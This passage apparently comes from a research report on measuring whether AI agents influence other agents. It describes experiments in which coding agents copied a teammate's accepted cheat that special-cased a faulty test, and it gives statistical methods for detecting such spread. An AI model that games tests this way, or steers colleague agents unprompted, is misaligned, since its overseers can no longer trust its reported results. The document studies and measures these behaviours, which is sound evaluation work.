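If the instruction raises the rate at which the colleague changes direction by 10 percentage points and the rate at which the agent attempts influence by 50 points, the estimated effect of an attempt is 20 points among runs in which the agent attempts influence only because of the instruction. This estimate is valid only if the instruction affects the colleague solely through attempts and never discourages an agent that would otherwise have made one. Both conditions can fail. For example, the instruction might make an agent neglect its own research, which could affect the colleague even if the agent never tried to persuade it.

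None of these estimates measures spontaneous shaping. The instructed effect shows what an agent can do when told to, but not how often it would do so unprompted. The baseline agent also posts findings that its colleague reads, so baseline drift already includes any influence the agent has in ordinary work. If an agent steered its colleague just as strongly without the instruction, the measured effect would be zero.

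To detect spontaneous shaping, evaluators would need to compare the uninstructed agent with another source of the same information. They could replace its posts with a plain list of its experimental results, or with posts it wrote while working with a different colleague. A difference in the colleague's behavior would show that the agent's presentation or its responses mattered. Determining whether the agent acted in order to have that influence would also require evidence about its reasons or a retraining test.

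### Copying a colleague's accepted shortcut

A very large effect can occur without any attempt to influence anyone. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave coding agents programming problems with one faulty test, which every correct solution failed. Vaid told the agents not to special-case the tests, but allowed them to stop and report the problem. Agents in teams could read a shared record of their teammates' submissions from the previous round. An automatic check marked code as accepted if it passed the visible tests, including the faulty one.

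Among agents who saw a colleague's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those whose record contained only honest work. These agents were in live teams, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. For instance, cheating may have been harder or less tempting on the problems where nobody had cheated yet.

Vaid removed this difficulty by planting records and varying their contents. With the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna, adding one accepted cheat to the record raised cheating from 44% to 96%. This 52-point increase is still large, but much smaller than the 90-point gap in the live teams. Most of the difference is in the baseline. Agents cheated 7% of the time when working alone and 33% of the time in the first round of a team, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the higher rate to a sentence in the team instructions stating that code passing the visible tests would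 be accepted.

The planted colleague was only a file containing code from an earlier run. It couldn't respond to the agent reading it, and the agent that wrote the code had been trying to pass its own tests. Agents copied the cheater about as often when it also endorsed its approach in the team chat (53 of 84) as when it did not (54 of 84). Even when the record presented the cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents repeated it. An evaluator who looked only at how much the co-player changed might mistake the source for an extremely effective shaper, when it had only left its work where others could see it.

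Part of the effect came from the environment. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when a line was added to say that an audit had reversed the acceptance. The automatic label seems to have signalled to agents that cheating was permitted, while the code showed them how. The effect also depended on the co-player. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The size of the change therefore depends on the colleague's code, the label and the agent reading them, so it can't measure the colleague's influence alone.

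Vaid also tested how long the influence lasted by moving agents on to a new problem with an empty record. Among agents that stayed in the same conversation, 70% cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. With 168 agents in each group, chance could explain that 7-point gap. Most of the influence apparently stayed in the context rather than passing into the notes.

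### How many runs a test needs

Suppose colleagues change research direction in 20% of baseline runs, a figure assumed here for illustration. An evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting a real increase, using the conventional 5% significance level. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rates in the two arms of the experiment, the number of runs needed in each arm is approximately

n = 7.85 · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

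Detecting an increase to 41%, about the size of the effect that Smith and colleagues found, requires about 72 runs per arm. Detecting an increase to 25% requires about 1,090, because the effect is roughly a quarter of the size and the number of runs needed grows with the inverse square of the difference.

Detecting spontaneous shaping may well require many runs. If an uninstructed agent tried to redirect its colleague in a quarter of runs, and succeeded as often as the instructed agents, the overall rate would rise by only about 5 percentage points. A test with 72 runs per arm would probably miss this, so finding no significant difference would be weak evidence that the agent never shapes its colleagues.

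Scoring errors further increase the number of runs needed. If a grader misclassifies 10% of runs in each direction, the rates of 20%, 25% and 41% appear as 26%, 30% and 42.8%. The larger effect then requires about 122 runs per arm and the smaller one about 1,970. Graders can make errors on this scale. In Vaid's first experiment, 22% of the submissions that an automatic detector flagged as cheating were not cheating, and Vaid had to revise the detector.

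The formula also assumes that runs are independent and that the evaluator makes only one comparison. Vaid's largest experiment had thousands of agents but only 12 networks, and the agents in each network could affect one another. If ten co-players share a partner and their outcomes have a correlation of 0.1, the evaluator needs 1 + (10 − 1) · 0.1 = 1.9 times as many co-players. Testing many pairs of models also means that each pair needs stronger evidence. Smith and colleagues planned for 216 comparisons and calculated that 100 runs per arm in a single scenario would reliably detect an effect for any one pair only if it was at least about 24 or 25 points.

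### What an evaluator can conclude

An evaluator with full control over the co-player can save and restore its weights, memory, context and files, and choose its partner. The evaluator can then compare matched runs to establish whether a partner changed what the co-player learned, how large the change was compared with ordinary variation, and through which of these channels it happened. The evaluator can also stop the co-player's learning or change its speed to see how the partner responds. These tests only require running the co-player's learning rule, not knowing what it is. To explain why the partner behaved as it did, the evaluator still needs access to the partner's training, or at least the ability to vary what the partner could gain.

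Partial control is more common. An evaluator may be able to restart conversations and edit what the co-player reads, but not inspect its weights or all of its memory. Several methods work under these conditions:

| Method | What the evaluator does | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (2026) | Samples a model's answers many times before and after it sees a peer's answer | Effects that build up over a long interaction |
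| *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) | Removes one piece of information and samples new answers | Information that reinforces an answer the model would have given anyway |
| *Counterfactual Likelihood Tests for Indirect Influence in Private Reasoning Channels* (2026) | Swaps an earlier passage and measures how likely the model finds the same later text | What the model would have written instead |

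These methods can show that particular information changed a particular response. They don't reproduce the whole trajectory, in which a changed response changes the partner's actions and therefore what the co-player reads next. If the evaluator can't restore the co-player's memory, the order of the tests may also affect the results, so it is safer to use each co-player once or randomise the order.

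An evaluator who can't control the co-player may still be able to choose its partner. Randomly assigning co-players to the suspected shaper or a baseline partner gives a valid estimate of the average effect of that choice, provided co-players in different groups don't influence each other. The estimate doesn't show which channel produced the effect or whether any particular co-player would have changed without the shaper.

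If the evaluator has only records of past interactions, even the average effect is uncertain. Two agents may become more alike because one influenced the other, because they read the same documents, or because they are copies of the same model facing the same task. The evaluator can sometimes use the records to rule out influence, for example when the co-player's behaviour changed before it had any contact with the suspected shaper or its work. The evaluator can also use them to choose cases worth testing under better control. A strong association does not establish that the partner caused the change, and Vaid's live teams show how far such an association can exceed the effect in a controlled experiment with the same model.
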